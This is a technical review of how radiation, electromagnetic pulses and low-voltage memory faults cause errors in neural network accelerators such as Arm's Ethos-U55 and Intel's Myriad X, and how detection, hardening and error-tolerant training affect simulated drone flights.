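The accumulator figures, up to 30% wrong answers, are high for the field. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) collected results from several studies of image networks, in which a single fault changed the output in about 0.1% to 1.6% of cases. Most of these studies flipped bits in a layer's finished output, where the 8-bit format limits the size of an error, and most used bigger networks.

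### What counts as an error in speech

A fault can change an output number in a speech recogniser, such as the score for the letter "e" in one short slice of sound. If the change is large enough, a different letter appears in the transcript, and the device may then carry out a different command.

The error rate depends greatly on whether one counts changed output numbers or changed classifications. In the digit-reading LeNet that Jonckers and colleagues simulated, almost 18% of the bit flips in the pooling registers of the smallest array changed an output number, but hardly any changed the classification. Counting every changed number would make these registers look like a serious weakness.

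Tyagi and colleagues count errors by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words spoken

For speech, the paper defines a silent error as a "decrease" in this rate, but it must mean an increase, since a lower rate is better. This measure does not count changes in the scores that leave the text unchanged, or faults that turn one wrong word into another.

Word error rate gives every word the same weight. If a driver says "do not call Anna", missing "not" and hearing "do" as "to" each count as one error in four words, but the former reverses the command while the latter is harmless. A device with a short list of commands can also match "turn lihts on" to the right one despite the misspelling. For a voice-controlled device, the number of wrong commands would be a better measure, but the study does not report it.

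Li and colleagues compared four definitions of an error in image networks: a new top answer, a top answer from outside the original top five, a change of more than 10% in the top score, and a change of more than 20%. All four gave nearly the same error rate in networks with 1,000 possible answers, but the rates differed widely in networks with ten, because a small disturbance could shift the scores without changing the top answer, and a new top answer usually came from the original top five. A speech recogniser that chooses among the letters of the alphabet is closer to the networks with ten answers, so the definition of an error probably matters more for speech than for most image networks.

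Word error rate can be misleading even when the hardware works. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, compared eleven speech recognition systems and found that some with similar rates failed in different ways. One recogniser got 10.1% of whispered words wrong on its own and 51.4% wrong when a filter first removed audio it classified as silence. Many speech devices use such a filter, and a fault in it could drop a whole sentence before any of it reached the accelerator.

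The safety limit is also a little odd for speech recognition. Tyagi and colleagues justify including speech recognition because it is used in aviation and air traffic control, but ASIL D is a standard for road vehicles. Even in a car, a recogniser used only to play music would not need to meet it.

### From FIT to errors per inference

The safety calculation starts from 10 FIT for all the chips in a safety-critical car system. Tyagi and colleagues give the accelerator a share of this in proportion to its area on a chip like Tesla's, which leaves 0.12 FIT for the version with 32 multipliers, 0.14 for 64, 0.17 for 128 and 0.27 for 256. A billion hours is 3.6 × 10¹² seconds, so for an accelerator that runs continuously and takes t seconds per inference,

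allowed errors per inference = FIT × t ÷ (3.6 × 10¹²)

With 0.12 FIT and 10 milliseconds, the result is 0.12 × 0.01 ÷ (3.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. That is one error in 3 million billion inferences. The limit depends directly on the assumed time:

| Time per inference | Limit at 0.12 FIT | Limit at 0.27 FIT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 3 ms | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
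| 10 ms | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 56 ms | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The paper states a running time of 0.3 milliseconds, but its limits, from 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, correspond to 3 milliseconds. Even 3 milliseconds looks too short, because ResNet-18 needs about 1.8 billion multiplications for a standard-size picture. With 32 multipliers and a clock speed of 1 GHz, which the paper uses elsewhere, these take at least 56 milliseconds. The simulated error rate covers the whole run, so the limit should be based on the real running time of the same network.

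With protection that added 15% to the accelerator's area, Wav2Letter's error rate fell to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. That is three times the paper's strictest limit but would just meet the limit for 10 milliseconds, so whether the accelerator passes could depend on which limit applies.

For an accelerator that never pauses, there is a simpler check that does not need the inference time. The study assumes 50 FIT per megabyte for flip-flops made in a 16-nanometre process, at which rate 20,000 flip-flops have 0.12 FIT between them. An accelerator with 200,000 flip-flops would therefore exceed the limit only if more than a tenth of all flips changed the answer. (A device that is idle most of the time has a lower rate per hour, since a flip between inferences usually does nothing.)

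The area shares are uncertain too. The paper gives 0.12 as the fraction of the Tesla chip's area that the smallest version would occupy. That fraction of 10 FIT is 1.2 FIT, but the paper uses 0.12 FIT, which implies a share of 1.2%. Both 12% and 1.2% seem too large. Arm's *Embedded ML Inference for Cortex-M Systems* gives the accelerator's area as about 0.1 square millimetres, and Tesla's chip is about 260 square millimetres. The share would then be 0.04% and the limit 0.004 FIT, some 300 times stricter than 1.2 FIT.

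Allocating the 10 FIT budget by chip area, a method the study takes partly from Li and colleagues, is questionable in itself. On a small chip where the accelerator took up a tenth of the area, the same circuit would be allowed 1 FIT, even though its role in the car was unchanged. An accelerator that detects pedestrians may warrant a larger or smaller share of the budget than its area suggests, depending on the car's other sensors and checks. The budget also has to cover permanent failures, which made up most of the raw failure rate of the Texas Instruments chip.

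Tyagi and colleagues leave out crashes because they are easier to detect than silent errors. This is reasonable for showing that the unprotected chip fails, since counting crashes could only raise its failure rate, but it is a weaker basis for saying that a protected version passes. For example, faults in the clock and power module cause crashes but no silent errors, so a calculation that counts only silent errors shows no benefit from protecting that module. If a crash could leave the car without a function it needs, the designers must either count it or show that the system restarts in time.

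Finally, the raw rate of 50 FIT per megabyte covers only alpha particles, which come mainly from traces of radioactive material in the chip and its packaging. It excludes the neutrons that caused the FPGA errors. The same group's Thales paper used 600 FIT per megabyte, which would make every result 12 times worse. Because some of the study's assumptions understate the accelerator's reliability and others overstate it, the results can't establish whether an unprotected Ethos-U55 meets ASIL D.

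### What protection costs

The ranking of the blocks does not depend on the safety limit, and it shows designers where protection is most worthwhile. Tyagi and colleagues compared three methods. The first is to duplicate a block and compare the two results. The others replace its flip-flops with hardened ones, which have extra circuitry that makes a flip less likely:

| Method | Extra area | Effect |
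|---|---|---|
| Duplicate the block | 107–114% of the block | detects every error, by assumption |
| Quatro flip-flops | 157% per flip-flop | 98% fewer flips |
| TSPC-DICE flip-flops | 46% per flip-flop | about 75% fewer flips; also blocks brief false signals |

Brief false signals arise when a particle hits the logic between flip-flops. Most fade, but a flip-flop, even a Quatro one, can store one of these signals as if it were correct data. Many earlier studies ignored such faults, but including them raised the error rate of every block.

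Neither kind of hardened flip-flop met the study's limits on its own, and duplication alone roughly doubled the area. Combining hardened flip-flops with duplication took less area. In every design that met the limits, the traversal unit and the weight decoder were duplicated. Most of the other blocks in the smaller versions had hardened flip-flops, but the version with 256 multipliers needed nearly every block duplicated.

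The paper gives the lowest extra area needed for protection as 38% in its summary and 53% in its results. The difference may arise because the introduction describes a design that protects four blocks, while the designs listed later protect all six. Either figure is about half the area that full duplication would add, or less. Moving to a 7-nanometre process would also help, since the blocks' error rates were on average 3.3 times lower at that size.

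The assumption that duplication catches everything is optimistic, because a few faults still caused failures in the duplicated mode that Tedeschi and colleagues simulated.

Li and colleagues had already proposed a finer version of the same idea, which hardens individual bits, mainly the high-order ones, where errors do the most damage. They estimated that this could cut errors in the arithmetic units' storage cells 100-fold while adding 20–25% to the area of those cells. Tyagi and colleagues apply one method to a whole block. Choosing bits within each block might reduce the overhead further, although the important bits are harder to identify in a control circuit.

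### Checking the range of activations

A range check can detect faults without a second copy of the hardware. Before deployment, developers run the network on many normal inputs and record the smallest and largest activation in each layer. During operation, software or a simple circuit compares each activation with these bounds. An activation outside them is probably the result of a fault.

Li and colleagues widened the bounds by 10% so that unusual but valid inputs would not set off an alarm. For three networks, the check caught 92.5% of the faults that changed the answer. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, it reduced the estimated error rate of Eyeriss from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT.

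A system can also repair the value and continue. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) tested several ways to do this on three larger image networks. Their check caught about 99% or more of the faults that changed an answer. Replacing an out-of-range value with zero generally worked better than reducing it to the upper bound, particularly when the fault was in a weight. One flipped weight can corrupt many activations, and reducing them all to the bound leaves many values still much too high. Using zeros cut wrong answers at least 38-fold, to about 1% of inferences or less.

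Geissler and colleagues also examined the remaining mistakes on images from traffic cameras. They counted a mistake as dangerous if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, for example when the network mistook a pedestrian for background. Faults in activations most often made the network classify objects as background, and up to 78% of the resulting mistakes were dangerous, compared with up to 41% for faults in weights. The repairs reduced dangerous and harmless mistakes by similar proportions.

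These results are for floating-point numbers, in which one bit flip can produce an enormous value. The Ethos-U55 uses 8-bit integers, where the method has much less to detect. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that in 91% of the activation layers tested, the recorded bounds were the lowest and highest values the 8-bit format allows. No 8-bit activation can fall outside those bounds, so the check detects nothing in those layers. The paper concerns deliberate flips, but the same limit applies to flips caused by radiation.

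Checking the 32-bit sums before the hardware clips them to 8 bits could still catch flips in the accumulator's high bits. It would probably miss many faults in the traversal unit, because multiplying the wrong numbers can easily give a sum of normal size.

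## Electromagnetic pulses against Intel's Myriad X vision chip

Tyagi and colleagues could flip any bit in the Ethos-U55 because Arm gave them its design. Companies that buy a finished chip rarely have the design, so they have to disturb the chip to find out how it fails. One way to do this is electromagnetic fault injection. A generator sends a short high-voltage pulse through a small coil just above the chip, which induces brief currents in the wiring below. These currents can flip stored bits, delay signals or disrupt the control circuits. Nobody fully understands how a particular pulse causes a particular error in a commercial chip. But the equipment costs far less than time in a neutron beam, and researchers can aim the pulse at one part of the chip.

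*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, May 2026) describes tests of single electromagnetic pulses on Intel's Myriad X, an ASIC for processing images. According to Intel, the chip combines a dedicated neural network accelerator with 16 programmable processors. The Neural Compute Stick 2 is a USB stick containing this chip. A host computer loads a network onto the stick once, then sends it images and receives scores. In the tests, a single pulse often left the stick giving almost entirely wrong answers, with no error message, until the host loaded the network again.

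### Drones with Myriad chips

Several consumer drones use the Myriad 2, the predecessor of the Myriad X. The Myriad 2's developer, Movidius (2016), which Intel was then buying, said that DJI had put the chip in every consumer drone it had announced so far that year, including the Phantom 4 and the Mavic Pro. The chip helps these drones avoid obstacles, follow moving objects and recognise gestures. According to an Intel announcement reprinted in TelecomTV's *Intel Movidius Myriad 2 VPU Enables Advanced Computer Vision and Deep Learning*, the DJI Spark also uses the chip, including to examine the ground before landing. AB Open's *Intel Movidius Myriad 2 VPU Chip Hits Skies* reports that the Ryze Tello, an 80-gram toy, uses it too.

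The link between drones and the Myriad X is weaker. Oh (2017) reported in *Intel Announces Movidius Myriad X VPU, Featuring ‘Neural Compute Engine’* that Movidius presented it as a chip for drones, smart cameras and headsets. The hardware company AAEON sold a small Myriad X board and promoted it for drones, according to Electronics-Lab's *Take Flight with AI Core X featuring Intel Movidius Myriad X VPU*. These announcements don't mention a finished drone with a Myriad X, and Kučerák's team tested only the USB stick, on a laboratory bench.

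### The experiment

The team removed the stick's casing and mounted a coil 1 millimetre wide on a positioning stage built from a 3D printer. They first ran about 16,000 trials to find settings that caused errors. Software varied the coil's position, its height and the voltage, and favoured settings that had already changed the network's accuracy. They found two sensitive spots about 7 millimetres apart. Pulses between these spots mostly made the stick hang.

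The search was designed to find faults, so its error rates are a poor guide to how often a pulse causes one. The team measured those rates separately at one of the two spots, with the coil 0.25 millimetres above the chip's package and pulses of 348 volts lasting 160 nanoseconds. They tested three image classifiers: ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-50, and VGG-11, an older design that ends in large, fully connected layers. Each network had 256 trials with a pulse one second after inference began and another 256 with a pulse one second before, when the chip was idle but the network was already loaded. In each of the 1,536 trials, the host loaded the network, checked its answer to a reference image, and had it classify 512 photographs. Without a pulse, the three networks classified 71–78% of the photographs correctly.

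| Network | Chip when pulsed | No change | Smaller loss of accuracy | Lasting collapse | Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | working | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | working | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | working | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | idle | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | idle | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | idle | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

"No change" means accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal, so a few of the 512 answers could still have changed. The team calls losses of 1 to 50 points minor, but a network that lost close to 50 points would get most images wrong. Some of these errors disappeared when the stick classified the same image again, which suggests the pulse had corrupted an activation, while others came back each time. A hang means the stick stopped responding or reported an error, and the host had to switch the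 stick's power off and on.

Bhasin, Jap and colleagues had already tested this model of stick in *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, using bursts of 50 pulses and a small digit-reading network. In 100 repetitions, 21% of the bursts caused a wrong answer and 32% a system error. They did not examine whether the wrong answers continued after the burst.

### What happens in a collapse

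When accuracy collapsed, the networks classified only 1–5% of images correctly. Reloading the network restored normal accuracy every time, so the pulse had corrupted something that the host loads with the network and the chip keeps using, without damaging the chip itself. The corrupted data could be the weights, the program that processes them, or settings such as scale factors and memory addresses. The team could not tell which, because the stick has no published way to read its internal memory.

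They recorded the full output of ResNet-50 in 22 collapses. In 12 of them, many scores were stuck at the limits of the chip's number format, ±1,023.5, and the network gave the same answer for every image. That answer varied between collapses even though the pulse settings were the same, so an attacker could not have chosen it. Bhasin and colleagues had seen similar jumps inside their smaller network, where values such as −1.5 became 2,046.

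In the other ten collapses, the scores stayed in their normal range but the answers were mostly wrong. The network still gave the same answers as its healthy version on about 23% of images. This does not fit well with the 2–3% accuracy the paper gives for ResNet-50 after a collapse. The healthy ResNet-50 is right on 78% of images, so a network that matches it on 23% should be right on roughly 18%.

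The results for the idle chip matter most for how designers check it. A drone might verify its network at start-up and then wait on the ground for several minutes. A pulse during the wait could corrupt the network, and every later answer would come from the corrupted version. Attackers can also bypass some start-up checks by disturbing the supply voltage. Checks therefore have to continue while the device is in use.

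### Comparing the three networks

Kučerák and colleagues suggest that designers could make a system more reliable by choosing a suitable network. The table gives little guidance for preventing collapses alone, because VGG-11 had the fewest collapses when the chip was working and the most when it was idle. Its rate of hangs changed in the opposite direction, and the team has no confirmed explanation.

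Collapses and smaller losses in accuracy both produce wrong answers without warning. Across both timings, one or the other occurred in 21% of trials with ResNet-18, 30% with ResNet-50 and 44% with VGG-11. ResNet-18 also had the fewest hangs overall. The team suggests that VGG-11's large final layers may absorb some of the damage, but that may just replace an obvious collapse with a partial loss that is harder to notice.

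Even this ranking may apply only to the spot tested. The published map of sensitive spots comes from trials with ResNet-50. Other networks use the chip's memory differently, so they may have different sensitive spots.

### What the rates mean outside the laboratory

The 18–31% figure is the chance of a collapse given a strong pulse at a known weak spot, not a failure rate for normal use. In a separate scan of the idle chip, the team aimed pulses at 2,750 random points and got only three clear collapses. Most errors other than hangs required the coil to be within about half a millimetre of the package. An attacker would have to open the device, and any corruption would disappear the next time it loaded its network.

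The host's software triggered the pulses with a timing uncertainty of milliseconds, so the team could not target a particular layer of the network. They tested only one stick and did not repeat the full series without pulses to rule out other causes. The pulses are still the most likely cause of the collapses, because the collapses were concentrated at particular spots and the results at one setting were almost identical on two different days.

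Radiation can also cause these kinds of failure. Casey, Wyrwas and Austin (2022), in *Recent Radiation Test Results on COTS AI Edge Processing ASICs*, exposed the same model of stick to heavy ions and protons at several US facilities and saw hangs and persistent wrong classifications. From the heavy-ion results, they estimated 0.083 such interruptions a day on an interplanetary mission, or one every 12 days.

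Radiation is a much smaller problem closer to Earth. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models on Myriad and Snapdragon Processors for Space Applications*, Dunkel, Swope and colleagues ran neural networks on two Myriad X chips aboard the International Space Station. The results matched those on the ground and they found no memory errors, although the station's structure and the Earth's magnetic field block part of the radiation.

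In *Proton single-event effects tolerance testing of a vision processing unit*, Badat (2025) measured cross sections of 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁹ cm² for various radiation effects in the Myriad X. If neutrons at sea level were as effective as the protons in that test, the formula used for the FPGA tests would give a rough estimate of 0.13 to 13 FIT for use on the ground. At the upper figure, one chip would have an event about every 8,800 years. Many of those events would be harmless, since simple processing of the object detector's output removed many of the wrong detections. This estimate covers radiation only, and nobody has measured how often electrical interference inside a working drone disturbs such a chip.

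### Watchdogs, reference images and voting

Kučerák and colleagues propose a different check for each kind of failure. They did not measure how well the checks work, though the restarts and reloads they used throughout the experiment always restored the stick.

A watchdog timer, which restarts an unresponsive device, detects every hang and uses almost no computing power, but it does not detect wrong answers. The experiment allowed the stick five seconds to respond, during which a drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 50 metres. The team recommends a limit just above the longest normal inference time, which could be a fraction of a second. After a timeout, the host must restart the stick and reload the network, and the paper does not state how long this takes. The drone needs another way to stay safe in the meantime, such as hovering.

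The host can check for a collapse by having the stick classify a reference image at regular intervals and comparing the answer with a stored one. At 30 frames a second, one check per second would use about 3% of the chip's capacity, and a collapse could affect up to about 30 frames before the host detected it. In the ten collapses with normal-looking scores, the answers still matched on 23% of images, so a single reference image could miss nearly a quarter of such cases. Repeating the check with the same image would probably not help, because a network with lasting corruption tends to give the same answer each time. Alternating between three different images would reduce the share missed to around 1%, if the matches were independent. Comparing all the scores instead of just the top answer would catch more.

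The paper's summary also states that nothing at the level of ordinary inference calls detects a collapse. That seems too pessimistic for the 12 cases with extreme scores. ResNet-50's scores normally lie between about −10 and 30, so the host could recognise a score of 1,023.5 as abnormal without extra inference.

The smaller losses are the hardest to detect because most answers remain correct. For these, the team proposes running the same inference on two or three independent accelerators. This would also catch most collapses, but a small drone would have to carry and power two or three chips. Repeating the inference on one chip avoids the extra hardware but takes two or three times as long. At 30 frames a second, three runs would have to fit into 33 milliseconds. Like the repeated runs in the FPGA tests, this method also misses lasting corruption.

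### Repairing weights without stopping

If a device can read its weights while it is running, it can check them directly. *NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji et al., 2025) presents a way to do this and repair errors without interrupting inference. It stores two separately trained networks with the same structure but different weights, along with the sum of each pair of corresponding weights, instead of three identical copies of one network.

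Suppose a weight is 5 in the first network and 12 in the second, so the stored sum is 17. If a bit flip changes the 5 to 69, the weights add up to 81 and no longer match the sum. The device then uses each network's checksum for that layer to find out which network has changed, and subtracts 12 from 17 to recover the 5. Until it has time to make the repair, it uses only the healthy network. When both are healthy, it averages their scores, which usually gives better accuracy than either network alone.

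Rajagede and colleagues tested NAPER on a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, with simulated bit flips in the weights. NAPER was about 40% faster than triple redundancy, mainly because it needs one comparison to check the weights instead of two. The time saved allows a larger network to run before each deadline, so accuracy was also higher, by an average of 4.2 percentage points at the shortest deadlines. Both methods need about three times the memory of a single unprotected network.

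A simpler alternative in the same tests used a checksum for each layer and kept a clean copy of the weights on disk. It needed less than 2% more memory. With MobileNet, a network designed for small devices, it was as fast as NAPER when there were no faults. However, it missed some deadlines while reloading weights, and it did not improve accuracy as NAPER did. NAPER's extra memory is therefore worthwhile mainly for a device that cannot pause for a reload.

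The tests do not show that NAPER is fast enough for flight. Rajagede and colleagues ran the video test at four frames a second so that triple redundancy could keep up. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 2.5 metres between those frames. They intend NAPER for systems that can tolerate an occasional missed deadline, and they measured its longest running times but did not prove an upper limit.

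NAPER also could not run on an unmodified Neural Compute Stick 2, because Intel's software does not let the host read the loaded weights back. Even on a chip that allowed this, NAPER would repair only weights, and the collapses may have come from a corrupted program or settings. NAPER can also restore a layer only if the damage is confined to one of the two networks or to the stored sums. If a pulse corrupted two of these at once, too few correct numbers might remain to recover the rest.

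## From bit errors to crashes in simulated drone flights

The tests on Intel's stick counted wrong classifications, which only indirectly measure danger for a drone. A drone acts on a continuous stream of results, and each action changes what its camera records next. A single wrong result may have no effect if the next one, a thirtieth of a second later, is right. It may also send the drone into a dead end, which makes the flight take much longer even if every later result is correct. Researchers therefore measure whole missions by the share of flights that reach their destination without a collision, and by the time and energy those flights take.

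The main experiments took place in simulators because reliable figures require hundreds of flights, many of which end in a crash. MAVFI flipped a single bit per flight in conventional navigation software. BERRY tested a neural network that steers the drone, with between almost none and more than a million permanently wrong bits in the network's memory. Such errors occur when a chip runs at too low a voltage.

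### One bit flip per flight

*MAVFI* (Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, 2021) simulates a drone finding its way through unknown surroundings. The drone's perception software turns depth-camera images into a cloud of points, enters them in a 3D map of small cubes marked free or occupied, and checks for imminent collisions. The planning software looks for a clear path by growing a tree of random routes until one reaches the goal. The control software issues flight commands to keep the drone on this path.

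The team flipped one bit per flight, at the level of individual processor instructions. They ran the software on a 14-core Intel i9 desktop processor and on the Arm Cortex-A57 cores of NVIDIA's TX2, a small computer for robots. The experiments show how a wrong number in the flight software affects a flight. They can't show how often a faulty accelerator would crash a drone, because both processors are general-purpose chips rather than neural network ASICs and the navigation software contained no neural network.

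Hsiao and colleagues left out memory faults because they assumed that ECC corrects them, and faults in the processor's control logic because it is a small part of the chip. They may have missed some serious failures by leaving out the control logic, since a control circuit was the most sensitive part of the Ethos-U55.

Planning and control were the most sensitive stages. In an environment with few obstacles, a bit flip in these stages lengthened the flight by up to 57.3% and lowered the success rate by up to 8%. Flips in the point cloud or the 3D map had little effect. If a flip marks an occupied cube in the map as free, the cubes around it still show the obstacle. The collision check was the exception in the perception stage, since a false alarm can make the drone plan a new route.

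Redundancy explains most of the difference. A map contains thousands of overlapping numbers, whereas a plan consists of a few coordinates and speeds, and the drone acts on each of them. When the team corrupted the values that pass between programs, errors in the estimated time to collision and in the next waypoint's position clearly affected the flight. As in floating-point neural networks, flips in the sign and exponent bits did the most damage.

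Hsiao and colleagues conclude that earlier research focused too much on perception. This criticism is fair for software of this kind, but a network that turns a camera image directly into a steering command has no map of overlapping cubes to reduce the effect of an error.

The team then tested four environments, with 100 flights without faults and 300 with a bit flip in each. They also repeated the faulty flights with two protection methods, 300 times each:

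| Environment | Success without faults | With one bit flip | With Gaussian check | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Farm | 100% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95% | 88.3% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Dense obstacles | 85% | 75.3% | 83.0% | 84.7% |

Without protection, 142 of the 1,200 flights with a bit flip failed, compared with about 60 that would have failed anyway, so roughly 7% of the flips turned a successful mission into a failed one. This is a rate per fault in running software and does not measure how often such faults occur. The success rate fell least on the farm, because a drone that strays from its path there has nothing to hit. Among dense obstacles, a flip could also lengthen a successful flight by up to 93.3%.

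### Detecting sudden jumps

A drone moves smoothly, so the numbers in its software normally change little from one moment to the next. Both protection methods rely on this and monitor the changes, checking only the sign and exponent of each number, where bit flips matter most.

Suppose the next waypoint is 12 metres away, which a computer stores as 1.5 × 2³. A moment later the distance is 11.5 metres and the exponent is still 3, so the change in the exponent is zero. If a bit flip then adds 16 to the exponent, the distance becomes more than 700 kilometres and the monitored value jumps by 16.

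The Gaussian check keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the changes in each monitored number. It raises an alarm when

|change − mean| > n × standard deviation

where the designer chooses n. The software then repeats the stage that produced the number. A brief fault has passed by then, so the second result should be correct.

The autoencoder is a tiny neural network that compresses the changes in all the monitored numbers into three values, then reconstructs the changes from those values. The team trained it on normal flights, so it reconstructs unusual combinations less accurately than normal ones. A large reconstruction error raises the alarm. The autoencoder can therefore detect a speed that does not fit the planned path, even when the speed is plausible by itself and the Gaussian check would miss it.

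The Gaussian check prevented up to 89.6% of the additional failures, and the autoencoder prevented all of them in two environments. Across all four environments, 74 flights failed with the Gaussian check and 63 with the autoencoder, but a difference of 11 in 1,200 flights could be due to chance. The autoencoder's advantage is clearer in the long flights. Among dense obstacles, it cut the worst delay from 93% to about 20%, while the Gaussian check cut it to about 35%.

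It also needs far less computing time than the Gaussian check, adding at most 0.0062% compared with 2.22%. After an alarm, it repeats only the control stage, which takes 0.46 milliseconds. The Gaussian check may have to update the map again, which takes 289 milliseconds, or plan a new path, which takes 83 milliseconds.

Slow computing lengthens flights, because a drone that reacts slowly also flies slowly. The longest flight took 115 seconds with the Intel processor. With the much weaker Arm cores, it took 322 seconds and used almost three times the energy. Additional hardware also lengthens flights, because it adds weight and heat. Using a model of drone performance, Hsiao and colleagues estimated that three copies of the processor would make flights 1.91 times as long on a DJI Spark, one of the small drones with a Myriad chip. On the simulator's own drone the factor was only 1.06, so triple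 redundancy can be practical on some drones.

### Memory cells that fail at low voltage

Repeating a calculation does not help if the memory returns the same wrong bit every time. This happens when a chip runs at too low a voltage. Designers have a strong reason to lower the voltage, because the energy per operation falls with its square, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter.

Memory cells on a chip differ slightly, and the weakest ones fail first as the voltage drops. The lowest voltage at which a chip shows no errors is its Vmin. On the 14-nanometre test chips behind the BERRY experiments, the share of wrong bits was about 2 in 100 million at 0.86 Vmin, 1 in 4,000 at 0.77 Vmin and 1 in 5 at 0.64 Vmin.

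At a given voltage, the same cells fail at every read and write. Reloading the weights, which restored Intel's stick after every collapse, would put them back into the same faulty cells. The faulty cells also differ from chip to chip, so a manufacturer cannot prepare a single corrected set of weights that works on every drone.

Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2023) point out in *BERRY* that ECC cannot repair every error because a group of bits may contain more than one faulty cell. But such groups would be rare at 0.77 Vmin. Their network has 1.1 MB of weights, of which about 2,200 bits would be wrong at that voltage. If the errors are independent and each group has 64 data bits and 8 check bits, only about 20 groups would contain two or more errors. ECC would add an eighth to the memory, and it could no longer correct a flip caused by radiation in a group that already had a faulty cell.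 Even so, the case for tolerating errors without ECC is much stronger at lower voltages than at the one the paper recommends.

### Training a flight policy with wrong bits

The network in BERRY is a flight policy, meaning it chooses the drone's next move directly from what the drone senses. It scores each of 25 possible moves, and the drone makes the move with the highest score. The score, called a Q-value, estimates the total future reward from making that move, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions.

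The network learns these scores by trial and error in the simulator. After each move, training compares the score it gave with a target:

target = r + γ × (highest score in the new situation)

Here r is the reward for the move, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the score and the target.

Wrong bits in the weights change the scores. If two moves have similar scores, even a small error can reverse their order and make the drone turn left when it should turn right. Because the wrong bits are permanent, the drone is likely to make the same mistake whenever it is in a similar situation.

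To make the network tolerant of bit errors, BERRY calculates every adjustment twice, once with the correct weights and once with a copy in which it has flipped bits at random. It adds the two adjustments and applies the sum to the correct weights. Training therefore favors weights that work with and without errors, which makes the network less likely to rely heavily on any single weight. BERRY also flips bits in the second network, which calculates the target.

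Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) had already used random bit errors to train networks in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, together with a limit on the size of the weights. BERRY applies the idea to a network that learns from its own actions. The effect on success rates was large:

| Share of wrong bits | Ordinary training | BERRY |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88.4% | 88.8% |
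| 1 in 10,000 | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 1 in 200 | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 74.8% |

The training flips bits at random, so it does not depend on a particular chip. It also worked with the error pattern of a real test chip whose faulty cells lined up in columns. With about 1 wrong bit in 1,500, the success rate on that pattern was 86.0%.

A drone that can train on board can learn to work around its own faulty cells. In simulated flights of a DJI Tello at 0.70 Vmin, on-board training raised the success rate from 63.8% to 84.8%. The training used 2,711 joules, not counting the energy for flying during it. After training, the drone used about 10 joules less per flight than with the standard BERRY policy at 0.77 Vmin, so it would take about 260 flights to save as much energy as the training used. If the faulty cells changed with temperature or age, the drone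 might have to train again before then.

Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) had earlier studied both brief and permanent faults in learned navigation. In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, they reported that two protection methods doubled the success rate and improved flight quality by 39%.

### How a detour cancels the saving

Drones use most of their energy to stay in the air. Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2024), in *MulBERRY*, a follow-up for groups of drones, measured a 3DR Solo and found that the rotors used 95% of the power and computing 5%. If the processor becomes s times more efficient and the flight takes L times as long, the energy for the flight changes by a factor of

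L × (0.95 + 0.05 ÷ s)

BERRY's result of s = 3.43 gives a factor of 0.965 × L. The saving is only about 3.5% if the flight takes the same time, and it disappears if the flight takes 3.7% longer. Even a processor that used no energy could not make up for a flight that took more than 5.3% longer.

BERRY's main simulations used the Crazyflie, a 27-gram drone, and show the same effect:

| Voltage | Processing energy | Success | Distance flown | Energy per flight | Missions per charge |
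|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 V | – | 88.4% | 14.9 m | 53.2 J | 55 |
| 0.86 Vmin | 2.77 times lower | 88.0% | 14.9 m | 47.2 J | 62 |
| 0.77 Vmin | 3.43 times lower | 88.4% | 14.9 m | 44.9 J | 66 |
| 0.74 Vmin | 3.69 times lower | 83.4% | 16.6 m | 49.1 J | 57 |
| 0.71 Vmin | 3.99 times lower | 74.4% | 19.5 m | 56.6 J | 44 |
| 0.64 Vmin | 4.93 times lower | 50.4% | 24.5 m | 67.8 J | 25 |

The number of missions is the success rate multiplied by the battery's energy and divided by the energy per flight, so failed flights reduce it. The best result was at 0.77 Vmin, where each flight used 15.62% less energy and the drone completed 18.51% more missions than at 1 volt. The success rate fell by less than 1%. Below that voltage, the processor used even less energy, but the drone took longer routes and crashed more often. At 0.71 Vmin, a flight used 6% more energy than at the normal voltage.

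### Where the 15.62% comes from

On the Crazyflie, computing takes 6.5% of the power, so the processor alone cannot account for a 15.62% saving. Most of the gain comes from a lighter heatsink, the metal part that carries heat away from the chip. A processor at lower voltage produces less heat, so it needs a smaller heatsink. Wan and colleagues calculate that lowering the voltage from 1.28 to 0.79 Vmin reduces the heatsink's mass from 3.26 to 1.22 grams.

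The lighter drone can accelerate at 7.56 metres per second squared instead of 6.37, so it can avoid obstacles at shorter notice, and its safe speed rises from 4.91 to 5.43 metres per second. At 0.77 Vmin, the average flight took 6.35 seconds, compared with 6.81 at 1 volt. By these figures, the processor accounts for about 2.5 of the 8.3 joules saved per flight and the rotors for about 5.8.

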